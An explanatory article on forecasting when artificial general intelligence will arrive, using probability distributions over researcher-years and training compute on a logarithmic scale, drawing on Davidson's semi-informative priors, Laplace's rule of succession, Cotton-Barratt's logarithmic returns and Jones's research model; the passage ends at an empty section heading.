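# Forecasting AGI on a logarithmic scale of researcher-years and compute

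## What the method forecasts and how a logarithmic scale works

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, software that can do the intellectual work people do. Some forecasts of when it will arrive start from the inputs to AI research, chiefly researchers' labour and the computation used to train AI systems. Forecasters can measure both inputs crudely and project them some years ahead. To turn those projections into a date, they also need to estimate how much of each input AGI will require, which is uncertain by many factors of ten.

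The usual solution is to express that ignorance as a probability distribution over the amount needed, on a logarithmic scale, and then calculate how much of the distribution the growing inputs will cover by each year. The fullest treatment is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually taken as the start of the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much labour and computation AI research has used, and that AGI still does not exist. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably assign, in 2021, to AGI arriving by a given year.

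The exercise leaves out everything AI systems have achieved and any judgment about how far along the field is. Davidson treats the result as a starting point to revise using other evidence. He admits that it overstates the chance of AGI in the first few years, since the best systems of 2021 clearly fell well short of it. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and other assumptions he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

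### Definitions

Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. A single program might do all the tasks, or several narrower programs might cover them together. Software that matched a good lawyer but cost a hundred times the lawyer's fee would not count.

A researcher-year is one year of work by one researcher. Forecasters count the total since the field began, so a field that employed 1,000 people for ten years has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train an AI system. Davidson tracks the largest amount that anyone has used to train a single system. In 2020 that system was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took around 3 × 10^23 FLOP (a 3 followed by 23 zeros) and cost about $4.6 million to train.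 The input requirement is the unknown amount of researcher-years or compute that developers would need to reach AGI.

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and that of 1,000,000 is 6. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 covers the same distance as going from 100,000 to 200,000, because each is one doubling. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. Doubling takes about 70 successive increases of 1%, a unit that Davidson uses heavily.

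### The two parts of a forecast

In a 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt used a simple model of a forecaster's uncertainty, in which a problem remains entirely unsolved until the resources spent on it reach a threshold, D, and is then solved completely. Because nobody knows D beforehand, the chance of success estimated at the start rises gradually with the total resources spent. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that this is a simplification, because some researchers' years are worth more than others' and luck plays a part. He believed a more careful treatment would change little, but left it for later.

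The first part of a forecast is a probability distribution over the threshold. Let F(x) be the probability that AGI requires at most x of the input. The second part is a projection of the input over time. Let C(t) be the amount that researchers or developers will have reached by the end of year t. If they build AGI as soon as they reach the threshold, the probability of AGI by the end of year t is F(C(t)).

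One correction remains. Developers have already reached some level, C(now), without building AGI, so the requirement must lie above it. The forecaster discards the probability below that level and scales up what is left:

P(AGI by year t) = [F(C(t)) − F(C(now))] / [1 − F(C(now))]

Subtracting the figure for one year from the figure for the next gives the probability that AGI arrives in the later year. F represents a view about how hard AGI is, on which there is little direct evidence, while C(t) depends on hiring, budgets and the price of computer chips. Two people who agree on how hard AGI is can still forecast different dates because they expect different budgets.

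### What the scale does to the probabilities

Suppose a forecaster assumes only that AGI will need at least 10^21 FLOP of training compute and at most 10^41. Davidson derives both bounds from biology. The lower bound is the computation a human brain performs in about two weeks, assuming an estimated 10^15 FLOP per second. He reasons that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for a couple of weeks to find the faults. The upper bound is an estimate of all the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Davidson calls the hypotheses behind these numbers highly speculative and does not literally believe them, but he uses them to set a range.

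The forecaster now has to spread 100% of probability across the range. A uniform distribution over the raw number of FLOP gives every additional FLOP the same chance of being the one that suffices. A log-uniform distribution gives every order of magnitude the same chance. The results have almost nothing in common:

| Training compute AGI requires | Uniform over raw FLOP | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
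| 10^40 to 10^41 FLOP | 90% | 5% |
| 10^39 to 10^40 FLOP | 9% | 5% |
| 10^38 to 10^39 FLOP | 0.9% | 5% |
| 10^21 to 10^38 FLOP | 0.1% | 85% |

The raw version puts 90% of the probability between 10^40 and 10^41 FLOP because nine tenths of all the numbers up to 10^41 lie there. A forecaster who uses it to express ignorance ends up nearly certain that AGI needs more than 10^39 FLOP. It gives a one in ten billion chance that the requirement is below 10^31 FLOP, the midpoint of the range in orders of magnitude, while the log-uniform version gives 50%. The log-uniform version suits a forecaster who does not know even the order of magnitude of the requirement.

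In a note in the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson calculates the probability of reaching AGI in each order of magnitude under the log-uniform version. The bounds are 20 orders of magnitude apart, so each order of magnitude starts with a 5% probability. Davidson then sets aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than the upper bound, which lowers the figure to 4%. By 2020 developers had passed through about 2.7 of the 20 orders of magnitude without reaching AGI, and spreading the freed probability over the rest raises the probability for each remaining one to about 4.5%.

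Davidson assumed that a dollar would buy a hundred times as much compute in 2036 as in 2020. If the largest training run of 2036 cost $100 million, an assumption he called conservative, developers would cover another 3.3 orders of magnitude of compute. That gives a 15% chance of AGI by then, or a little under 1% a year on average. Under the same assumptions about how hard AGI is, a $100 billion run would cover 6.3 orders of magnitude and raise the chance to about 28%.

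### Laplace's rule of succession

The calculation above needs a ceiling, and many forecasters doubt that they have one. Davidson's main approach works without one. It starts with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event using only a count of past successes and failures.

Laplace's own example was estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before any evidence every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. He then updated on the record. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report from a research institute that studies AI trends, describes the result as adding one "virtual" success and one "virtual" failure to the real ones before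 dividing successes by attempts. Without these additions, the fraction would wrongly make tomorrow's sunrise certain after only three days, and AGI next year impossible after 64 years without success.

Davidson first applies the rule with each calendar year as a trial. From 1956 to the start of 2020 there were 64 failures. Adding the two virtual observations makes 66, of which one is a success, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. Each further failure lowers the chance slightly, to 1/67, then 1/68. The probability of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

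The rule works poorly at the start of the record. With no observations, it has only one virtual success and one virtual failure, so it gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone applying it at Dartmouth in 1956 would have estimated a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Even in 1956, people knew that ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of AGI in the first decade falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

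Davidson's objection holds even if these oddities no longer matter, as a defender of the rule could reply. With months as trials, there have been 768 failures and there are 192 trials to come by 2036, and the rule still gives a 20% chance of AGI by then. But under Laplace's rule, the record of failure is the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year. A sensible person in 1956 already had a second reason, which is that large technical ambitions tend to take decades. Adding that reason lowers the estimates for both 1956 and 2036.

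Davidson therefore keeps Laplace's way of learning from failure but replaces the 50% with what he calls the first-trial probability, the chance of success one assigns to the first trial before seeing any results. When each trial is a calendar year, his central value is 1 in 300, which he reached by comparing AGI with other technologies that scientists set out to build. This lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 20% to about 4%, mostly because the starting value is lower. The 64 years of failure reduce the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so Davidson holds that the absence of AGI so far is weak evidence against its arrival in the near future.

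Another problem with calendar years is that each counts as one trial, whether the field stood still or doubled in size. Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the largest amount of training compute used so far. The number of trials between two levels of an input depends only on their ratio, so it corresponds to a distance on a logarithmic scale. When an input grows quickly, each year contains many trials. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute.

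### Where the method comes from

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen wrote an early paper of this kind, *Predicting AGI*, in 2013. According to the *New Paper* announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein was a research associate, they forecast when people would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needed, which they compared to an aircraft starting to taxi. They proposed a Pareto distribution for the waiting time, which has a long tail towards late dates. A year later, Cotton-Barratt took up their model, widened the question to any problem of unknown difficulty, such as fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics, and suggested treating each doubling of resources as equally likely to bring success. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society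 profoundly. As Epoch AI summarises her framework, it treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress, which gives forecasters something concrete to measure. In 2021, her colleague Davidson used her projections of computing costs and considered researcher-years alongside compute. Later compute-based models have kept Cotra's central comparison between the compute a system would need and the compute developers can afford.

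### The steps of a forecast

A forecaster who works this way proceeds roughly as follows.

1. Define the milestone, including any condition on cost.
2. Choose an input, such as total researcher-years or the largest training run, and estimate how much of it the field has used so far.
3. Decide where to start counting failures. Davidson mostly uses 1956; for compute he also considers starting at 10^21 FLOP, on the view that no smaller training run could have produced AGI.
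4. Choose a distribution over the logarithm of the input requirement. This takes either a floor and a ceiling, or a first-trial probability and a rule for how quickly failures should lower it.
5. Remove the probability that lies below the level already reached, and scale up the remainder.
6. Project the input forward year by year, with a slow and a fast version where budgets are in doubt.
7. Read off the probability that each year's growth covers.
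8. Repeat the exercise for other inputs and average the results, keeping some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Davidson's central case begins with 30% each on calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% on impossibility. He then shifts weight away from whichever versions gave AGI the best chance of arriving before 2020.

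## Why equal percentage increases are given equal weight

Davidson gives every 1% increase in an input the same unknown chance of producing AGI, although a 1% increase takes a hundred times as much work at a million researcher-years as at 10,000. One argument for this is based on how little anyone knows about the difficulty of AGI. Another is based on economists' findings about how research turns into technology, though it also relies on a premise about ignorance.

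### Not knowing the order of magnitude

Giving every child a laptop would be expensive, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well because the work repeats a known task. Nobody can do the same for developing an economical fusion reactor. Cotton-Barratt proposes a test for problems like fusion. A forecaster who does not know the order of magnitude of the difficulty should not be able to name any amount X for which the requirement has more than a 30% chance of falling between X and 10X. He offers 30% as a rough figure that others may set higher or lower.

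If no factor of ten can hold more than 30% of the probability, three neighbouring ones hold at most 90%, so the distribution has to cover more than three orders of magnitude. The uniform distribution over raw FLOP breaks the 30% limit, but the log-uniform distribution and Davidson's central researcher-year case easily satisfy it. Davidson's case begins with about a 6% chance of AGI for each doubling of total researcher-years, or roughly 17% for the first factor of ten.

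The distribution should also be smooth, because someone this unsure has no reason to favour one figure strongly over its neighbours. It should have a single peak, unless the forecaster has several distinct ideas about how people might solve the problem. A wide, smooth curve with one peak is never very far from flat, so Cotton-Barratt replaces it with a box: zero below the lowest plausible requirement x, flat on the log scale up to the highest plausible requirement y, and zero above. He admits this is crude, but in his illustration the box is wrong by not much more than a factor of two over the central range.

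With the box, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is:

P(success by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Doubling z adds the same amount, ln 2 / ln(y/x), wherever z started, so the expected return grows with the logarithm of the resources. If x is 10,000 researcher-years and y is 100 million, each doubling covers 7.5% of the logarithmic range between them. Judged before any work begins, the researcher-year that follows the first 100,000 has about a 1 in 920,000 chance of being the decisive one, and the one that follows the first million has about a 1 in 9.2 million chance.

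After the usual correction for a field that has used z units without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)). In the example, this is 1 in 690,000 after 100,000 researcher-years and 1 in 4.6 million after a million.

Someone with no idea how much work AGI will take would want a distribution whose shape did not depend on whether they counted researcher-years or researcher-days. Cotton-Barratt notes that this requirement leads to a power law and, given the failures so far, to the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen used. In that distribution, the chance that the next unit of work succeeds is α/z, where z is the amount of work done so far and α controls how thick the tail is. A 1% increase takes z/100 units of work, so its chance of success is about α/100 at every z, which is the reason for counting in percentages.

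People usually know more about a problem than these formulas account for. Both formulas give another $100 spent on fusion today a small chance of solving it today, although anyone can see that it won't. Cotton-Barratt replies that a funder cares about the long-run effect of extra money, which depends little on the next few dollars.

### Fields with many problems

The box describes a forecaster's beliefs about one problem. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that whole research fields show roughly logarithmic returns in practice. He assumes that a field contains many problems, that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. He also assumes that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest.

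Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first, and each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about the same number of problems. Solving the problems in each order of magnitude then brings about the same benefit, but takes ten times the resources needed for the previous one. Every doubling of total resources therefore brings roughly the same benefit.

The result changes somewhat if researchers cannot tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled this with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total work rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns, because researchers concentrated on fewer remaining problems. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that the effect matters much outside such models, since real fields tend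 to find new questions as they grow.

Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated linearly while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, although running out of easy targets may be only part of the cause. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. Under a square-root law, each doubling of effort yields about 1.4 times as much as the previous doubling. AI was a young field for much of the period since 1956, so equal weighting may fit its early decades badly. However, Cotton-Barratt is unsure whether counting contributors measures progress well.

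Manufacturing is a more complicated case because each doubling of a product's output tends to lower its cost by a fixed percentage, a pattern known as an experience curve. Cotton-Barratt explains it by assuming that breakthroughs multiply, so two that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. The number of breakthroughs then grows with the logarithm of experience, while performance grows as a power of experience. Economists' standard model of research has the same structure.

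### From researcher-years to technology

Davidson takes his link between research and technology from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers at a given moment, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present researchers. If φ is positive, existing knowledge makes them more productive. If it is negative, each advance makes the next one harder, perhaps because people have already found the easy ideas. If it is zero, a researcher-year always adds the same amount to A.

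Davidson solves the equation for φ below 1:

1. Divide both sides by A^φ, which gives A^(−φ) · dA/dt = δ · L.
2. Add up both sides over time. The right-hand side becomes δ · R, where R is total researcher-years. The left-hand side becomes A^(1−φ) / (1−φ), provided that A was negligible at the start.
3. Solve for A. The result is A = k · R^m, where m = 1/(1−φ) and k is a positive constant.

A 1% rise in R multiplies A by 1.01^m, whether R was a thousand or a million. With φ = 0.5, for instance, m is 2 and A grows with the square of R. Each 1% rise in researcher-years then raises technology by 2.01%, which is the same as two successive rises of 1%. Other values of φ give other percentages, but in each case the percentage stays the same as R grows:

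| φ | m | Effect on A of a 1% rise in R | Effect on A of doubling R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | +10.5% | × 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +2.01% | × 4 |
| 0 | 1 | +1% | × 2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | +0.5% | × 1.41 |
| −2 | 0.33 | +0.33% | × 1.26 |

Changing φ therefore only stretches or shrinks the log axis. If each doubling of technology has a fixed chance of bringing AGI, each doubling of research also has a fixed chance, which is larger when φ is higher. Davidson estimates the chance per trial separately, through the first-trial probability, so he doesn't need to choose a value of φ.

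The argument holds only if φ is below 1. If φ is exactly 1, integrating both sides gives ln A = δ · R plus a constant. Each additional researcher-year would then raise technology by the same percentage, without diminishing returns, so the natural trial would be a single researcher-year.

Step 2 of the derivation also makes the simplifying assumption that the field began with almost no technology. AI inherited a good deal from mathematics and electronics, so the formula becomes accurate only once the field's own contribution outweighs what it inherited. The closer φ is to 1, the longer that takes.

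In the equation, a thousand people working for a year also add as much technology as a hundred people working for ten years, apart from the effect of φ. People working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts, which economists represent by replacing L with L^v, where v lies between 0 and 1. Davidson says this would not change his results. If the workforce grows at a steady rate, the running total of L^v is proportional to R^v, so A is still a power of R. But a sudden hiring boom would add less technology than the jump in R suggests.

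### The premise about technology

Jones's equation connects research to technology. To connect technology to AGI, Davidson adds the premise that each 1% rise in the level of technology, A, has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He calls this claim non-trivial. He makes it because he does not know even the order of magnitude of the technological advance that AGI requires, and because each successive 1% rise seems to him to involve a similar amount of qualitative progress.

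His first reason is Cotton-Barratt's argument from ignorance, applied to technology instead of labour. The economics therefore shows only that anyone who accepts a log scale for technology should also accept one for researcher-years, as long as φ is below 1. It doesn't independently prove that the log scale is right.

The obvious alternative is to give equal absolute increases in A the same chance of bringing AGI. With φ = 0.5, each doubling of a field's total researcher-years multiplies A by 4, so three doublings raise it from 1 to 4 to 16 to 64. These doublings add 3, 12 and 48 units, so before work begins, a forecaster would consider each one four times as likely to bring AGI as the one before it. With φ = 0, each doubling is twice as likely as the last, because every researcher-year has the same chance of bringing AGI. With φ = −1, each is still 1.4 times as likely. In all three cases,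 most of the probability moves towards the highest totals the forecaster considers possible.

Davidson finds it unappealing to give equal weight to equal absolute increases. Each successive 1% of progress would then be more likely to produce AGI than the last, but his impression is that impressive breakthroughs have not become more frequent with each 1% increase. His uncertainty about the technology AGI requires would also span far fewer orders of magnitude.

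That judgment depends on how one measures technology. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for estimating the returns to research, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that it may be unclear whether A should stand for some measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. Progress in computer chess, for example, could mean a rise in an engine's Elo rating or a fall in the computation it needs to play at a given standard, and a 1% improvement in one is not a 1% improvement in the other. Their rule is to choose a measure on which exponentially growing inputs eventually produce exponentially growing technology. That makes Jones's equation usable, but it doesn't settle whether AGI is equally likely to arrive during each equal percentage increase in the chosen measure.

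### Three ways to define a research trial

Davidson compared three units of research effort, each with a different assumption about diminishing returns. The first is a researcher-year. The second is a 1% rise in the number of researchers working in a given year, with the count restarting each year. The third, which he prefers, is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years so far.

Suppose a field has 10,000 researcher-years of past work and employs 1,000 people this year. The table below shows the number of trials this year, and how that number changes if the field employs twice as many people or has twice as much past work.

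| Definition of a trial | 1,000 researchers, 10,000 past researcher-years | 2,000 researchers, 10,000 past researcher-years | 1,000 researchers, 20,000 past researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% rise in the year's researchers | 694 | 764 | 694 |
| 1% rise in total researcher-years | 9.6 | 18.3 | 4.9 |

Only the changes along a row matter, because the rows use different units and a forecaster would give each kind of trial its own chance of success. Counting single researcher-years assumes no diminishing returns. Counting percentage increases in the year's workforce assumes steep diminishing returns within the year, since doubling the staff adds only 10% more trials, but past work makes no difference. Counting percentage increases in the total assumes diminishing returns both within the year and from past work. Doubling the staff still nearly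 doubles the trials, because one year is a small part of the total. Doubling the past work roughly halves them.

The definitions also give different numbers of trials when a field's workforce grows exponentially. The number of trials per year rises by a larger amount each year if each researcher-year is a trial, rises by a steady amount if the forecaster counts the year's workforce, and stays constant if the forecaster counts the running total. If the workforce grows at 11% a year, for example, counting the running total gives about ten trials every year.

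Davidson rejects single researcher-years as a unit. They would fit Jones's equation if φ were exactly 1, but he sees no empirical support for that value. They would also fit if φ were 0 and equal absolute rises in technology had equal chances of producing AGI. They also have the strange implication that after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, a forecaster would be as confident as ever of success in the following year. Failure lowers the estimated chance per researcher-year roughly in inverse proportion to the total already spent, but an exponentially growing field adds researcher-years in a fixed proportion to that total, so the two effects cancel. Using this unit also produces a sharp spike of probability around particular dates.

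Counting single researcher-years does not always make AGI look closer. If the forecaster first fixes the chance of success over a century of exponential growth, this method puts most of that chance near the end of the century and very little in the early decades.

Davidson thinks counting increases in each year's workforce gives plausible results, but he could not find a simple connection between that definition and Jones's equation, so he prefers the running total. He concedes that none of the three definitions allows for the possibility that a field attracts researchers because it is making good progress. The rapid growth in the number of AI researchers may itself be evidence that AGI has come closer.

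### The evidence on diminishing returns

To argue that φ is below 1, Davidson relies on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, and on Jones's original argument. If φ were 1, the growth rate of technology would be proportional to the number of researchers. Bloom and co-authors estimate that the effective number of researchers in American R&D grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, which is about a 34-fold increase. Technology nevertheless kept growing at a roughly constant rate.

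Economists summarise such data with a ratio, r, which Bloom and co-authors call the returns to research effort. In the long run, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Erdil and colleagues derive it from the exponents in Jones's equation. If researchers working at the same time do not reduce each other's productivity, r equals the exponent m in A = k · R^m. If productivity grew by 1% a year while research inputs grew by 4.3%, r would be about 0.23, and doubling total research would raise technology by about 17%.

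Returns to research can be much higher in software. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years. He estimates that total AI researcher-years roughly doubled over that time, so one doubling of research accompanied about 5.5 doublings of efficiency, an r of about 5.5. This figure comes from a single benchmark and attributes the whole gain to labour. The difference from 0.23 matters less for the log scale than it might seem, because a higher r makes the percentage improvement from each doubling of research larger but still the same from one doubling to the next.

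Erdil and colleagues also report two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira. The 2018 analysis found weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas, which in Jones's terms suggests a φ somewhat below 1. The 2020 analysis found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, as expected if people working in parallel partly repeat each other's work. Both results support diminishing returns, but they leave more doubt about whether researcher-years alone are a sufficient measure of effort, because the timing of the work also matters.

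The data behind such estimates are weak, and the survey describes several problems that apply directly to AI:

- Researchers' labour may be only part of the input. Progress in software efficiency also depends on the computation available for experiments, and a study that counts only people will credit them with gains that came from computers.
- The boundary of the field is uncertain. For chess engines, one could count the people on the leading projects or everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow count often grows much faster, because it starts from a lower base.
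- The latest recruits may be less productive than the average researcher. Dividing research spending by wages does not fully correct for this.
- Analysts often have to infer technology from a model. Estimates of an economy's productivity change with the way economists measure education, capital and output.

Bloom and co-authors abandoned many possible case studies because they could not match research inputs to outputs. For example, they had a long series of data on the falling price of light, but the fall depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all the research involved.

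According to Erdil and colleagues, often no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than a model in which research input has no effect. Estimates too imprecise to reliably detect an effect can hardly establish its exact mathematical form. Progress has been steady while the workforce has grown, which is good evidence against φ = 1, but the main reason to treat every 1% increase alike is still that we don't know how much research input AGI will require.

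Progress can also come in jumps. The open-source chess engine Stockfish became steadily more efficient between 2013 and 2024, apart from a large jump in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Jones's equation treats progress as smooth and leaves out these jumps. A forecast of a threshold should allow for them, because a field could make many 1% steps in technology at once, with hardly any change in total researcher-years.

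### Objections

Some projects are known in advance to require a large minimum amount of resources. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task that combines a predictable part requiring 1,000 units with a part of unknown difficulty. Suppose the unknown part is equally likely to fall in each of the six orders of magnitude between 1 and a million. Half the time it needs less than 1,000 units, so the total has a 50% chance of lying between 1,000 and 2,000. The doubling from 100,000 to 200,000 has only a 5% chance. Equal weighting therefore fails near the minimum, though it works well far above it. Subtracting the known amount and applying the log scale to the rest fixes the problem.

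Equal percentage increases don't get equal weight when people know a slow method that would certainly work. If that method takes 100,000 units and someone might find a quicker one, some of the probability is spread over lower amounts and the rest is concentrated near 100,000. For example, a forecaster convinced that rerunning evolution on computers would produce AGI would concentrate much of the probability around 10^41 FLOP.

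AGI may also require several achievements, perhaps in a fixed order, which would make success in the first few years much less likely than equal weighting implies. When the difficulties of the steps span many orders of magnitude, the hardest step usually takes most of the total effort. If three steps each require an unknown amount of effort, spread evenly over six orders of magnitude and independent of the other steps, the hardest step falls in the top order of magnitude 42% of the time and in the bottom one less than 0.5% of the time.

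Davidson accepts the point about early years. One response is to start counting failures later, say in 1966 if AGI was out of reach for the first decade. He admits, though, that the chance would have risen gradually. He also built models in which AGI requires completing several tasks. With the chance of AGI in the first century held at about 25%, these models gave probabilities within a factor of two of his simple model's after 20 to 50 years of work. By then, some of the tasks may be finished, and the forecaster does not know how many remain.

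This reply works only if the forecaster does not know. Davidson also calculated the chance of AGI when particular tasks are known to remain unsolved after 64 years, applying Laplace's rule to each task and treating the tasks as independent. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% with one task left to 4% with two and 0.8% with three. The chance by 2120 falls proportionally much less, from 61% with one task to 22% with three. He considers the independence assumption aggressive, since it means that success on 997 tasks doesn't raise the estimated chance of solving the last three. Still, someone who can name several unrelated obstacles has good reason to put less weight on the next few doublings.

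Failure may also reflect a bad approach instead of a hard problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models someone who can divide effort among several approaches and spend resources thinking of new ones. Some approaches are flawed and will never succeed. The others can succeed, and do so faster if the problem is easy. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones if the difficulty is unknown, but never returns to them if it is known. The problem in Wu's model is either easy or hard, so the model cannot show whether a log scale is right. But it does show that total effort isn't enough to judge difficulty. A million researcher-years on one flawed approach would be much weaker evidence about the difficulty of AGI than the same effort spread over many approaches.

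Finally, returns to research might be better than logarithmic. Suppose researchers generate many candidate designs and keep the best. If a few designs are vastly better than the rest, and researchers can recognise them, the best one found can improve as a power of the number tried. With a Pareto distribution whose tail exponent is 2, trying a hundred times as many designs gives a best result about ten times as good. If quality instead follows a normal distribution, returns are worse than logarithmic, since the best of 100 designs is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 only 3.9.

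In such a search, quality measured directly grows faster than logarithmically with effort, but the search still fits Davidson's framework. If quality grows as a power of effort, each 1% increase in effort raises quality by a fixed percentage, as in A = k · R^m. Equal percentage increases would not deserve equal weight if technology grew exponentially with total research, because each additional researcher-year would then bring the same percentage gain regardless of how many came before. A century of growing research staffs and steady progress is evidence against this case, in which φ = 1.

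## Measuring researcher-years and compute

A forecaster using a log scale needs to know by what factor an input has grown and by what factor it will grow before a given year. The absolute amount matters much less, which helps because nobody has a reliable count of the world's AI researchers and AI companies publish little about the computation they use.

### Errors in level and errors in growth

Suppose that half the people in a count of AI researchers do no research, and that this was as true in 1956 as it is now. Every total is then twice too high, but the ratio between any two totals is still correct. So is the number of 1% trials between them:

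number of trials = ln(later total / earlier total) / ln(1.01)

A constant error matters slightly more if the forecaster fixes the distribution's bounds in absolute terms. In the log-uniform calculation with bounds of 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, growth of 3.3 orders of magnitude after 2020 gave a 14.8% chance of AGI. If GPT-3 had used three times as much compute as estimated, and later growth were the same, the chance would be 15.1%.

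Errors in the estimated growth rate of compute accumulate over time. Over ten years, compute increases by about 7 orders of magnitude if it grows fivefold a year and about 6 if it grows fourfold. In the log-uniform version, the extra order of magnitude adds about 4.5 percentage points to the probability of AGI.

Davidson calculated the effect for researcher-years. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American R&D, would have the same 4% chance of AGI by 2036 as in his calendar-year version. He then tried several growth rates for AI, holding each one constant from 1956 to 2036:

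| Annual growth in AI researcher-years | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% |
| 7% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 11% |

The chance rises less steeply than the growth rate, because a faster-growing field has also gone through more failed trials by 2020.

### Counting researchers

Davidson's trials depend on the total researcher-years accumulated so far, which can grow at a different rate from the workforce. In a field whose workforce has long grown at 11% a year, this total is about ten times the current headcount. If the workforce suddenly began growing at 30% a year, the total would grow by 13% in the first year and 15% in the second, and its annual growth wouldn't reach 20% until the fifth. A forecaster who used the workforce's growth rate instead of the total's would count far too many trials during a boom.

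Davidson wanted the average growth in the number of AI researchers, ideally adjusted for their quality, but none of his sources reported it. He worked from substitutes:

| What the source counts | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| Attendance at the largest AI conferences, 2011–2018 | 21% |
| Researchers who published on AI, 2018–2019 | 19% |
| 200,000 researchers worldwide in 2017 (a study by the technology company Tencent), from an assumed 10 in 1956 | 17% |
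| 22,400 published researchers in 2019, from an assumed 10 in 1956 | 13% |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years (AI Index 2019) | 11.4% |
| AI publications, 1980–2019 (OECD) | 9% |
| AI publications, last ten years of the same series | 3% |

He preferred the AI Index figure and used 11% for his central estimate. The two headcounts in the table differ by a factor of nine, but the growth rates they imply differ by only four percentage points because the difference is spread over six decades. The assumed starting point matters about as much. Starting with 50 researchers in 1956 instead of 10 would lower the average growth rate needed to reach 22,400 from 13% a year to 10%.

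The recent figures differ more. Conference attendance grew by 21% a year during roughly the same decade in which the OECD's count of publications grew by 3%, and neither directly measures the number of researchers. Attendance probably reflects excitement about a few fashionable methods, while a broad count of publications includes parts of AI that were growing slowly or shrinking.

Paper counts are also becoming a worse substitute for the number of researchers. They give the right growth rate if the number of papers per researcher stays constant. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. If AI researchers are using AI to write more papers each, extending Davidson's series past 2019 would overstate the growth in researchers.

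A forecaster also has to decide whether to count everyone who publishes on AI or only the staff of the few companies that train the largest models. Suppose these companies' share of all AI researchers rose from 1% to 10% over a decade, while the whole field grew at 11% a year. The narrow count would have grown at about 40% a year. Someone who believes that only these companies are making progress towards AGI might prefer that figure, but would then need to change the chance per trial too. Davidson's benchmark of 4.3% growth describes all American R&D, and individual fields can grow much faster. When he compared AI with a field growing at 8.6% a year, near the top of the range in his data, his central estimate fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. A narrow count of AI researchers needs an equally narrow comparison, which would cancel part of the increase from using that count.

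Differences in researcher quality affect the growth rate only if average quality changes over time. If the average recruit has always been half as productive as the field's founders, the growth rate stays the same. But if average productivity falls by 2% every year as the field expands, 11% growth in people becomes about 9% growth in useful labour. A broad count with a stable definition is the safest choice, because if the definition changes partway through a series, an error in the number of researchers becomes an error in the growth rate too.

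### Counting AI agents as researchers

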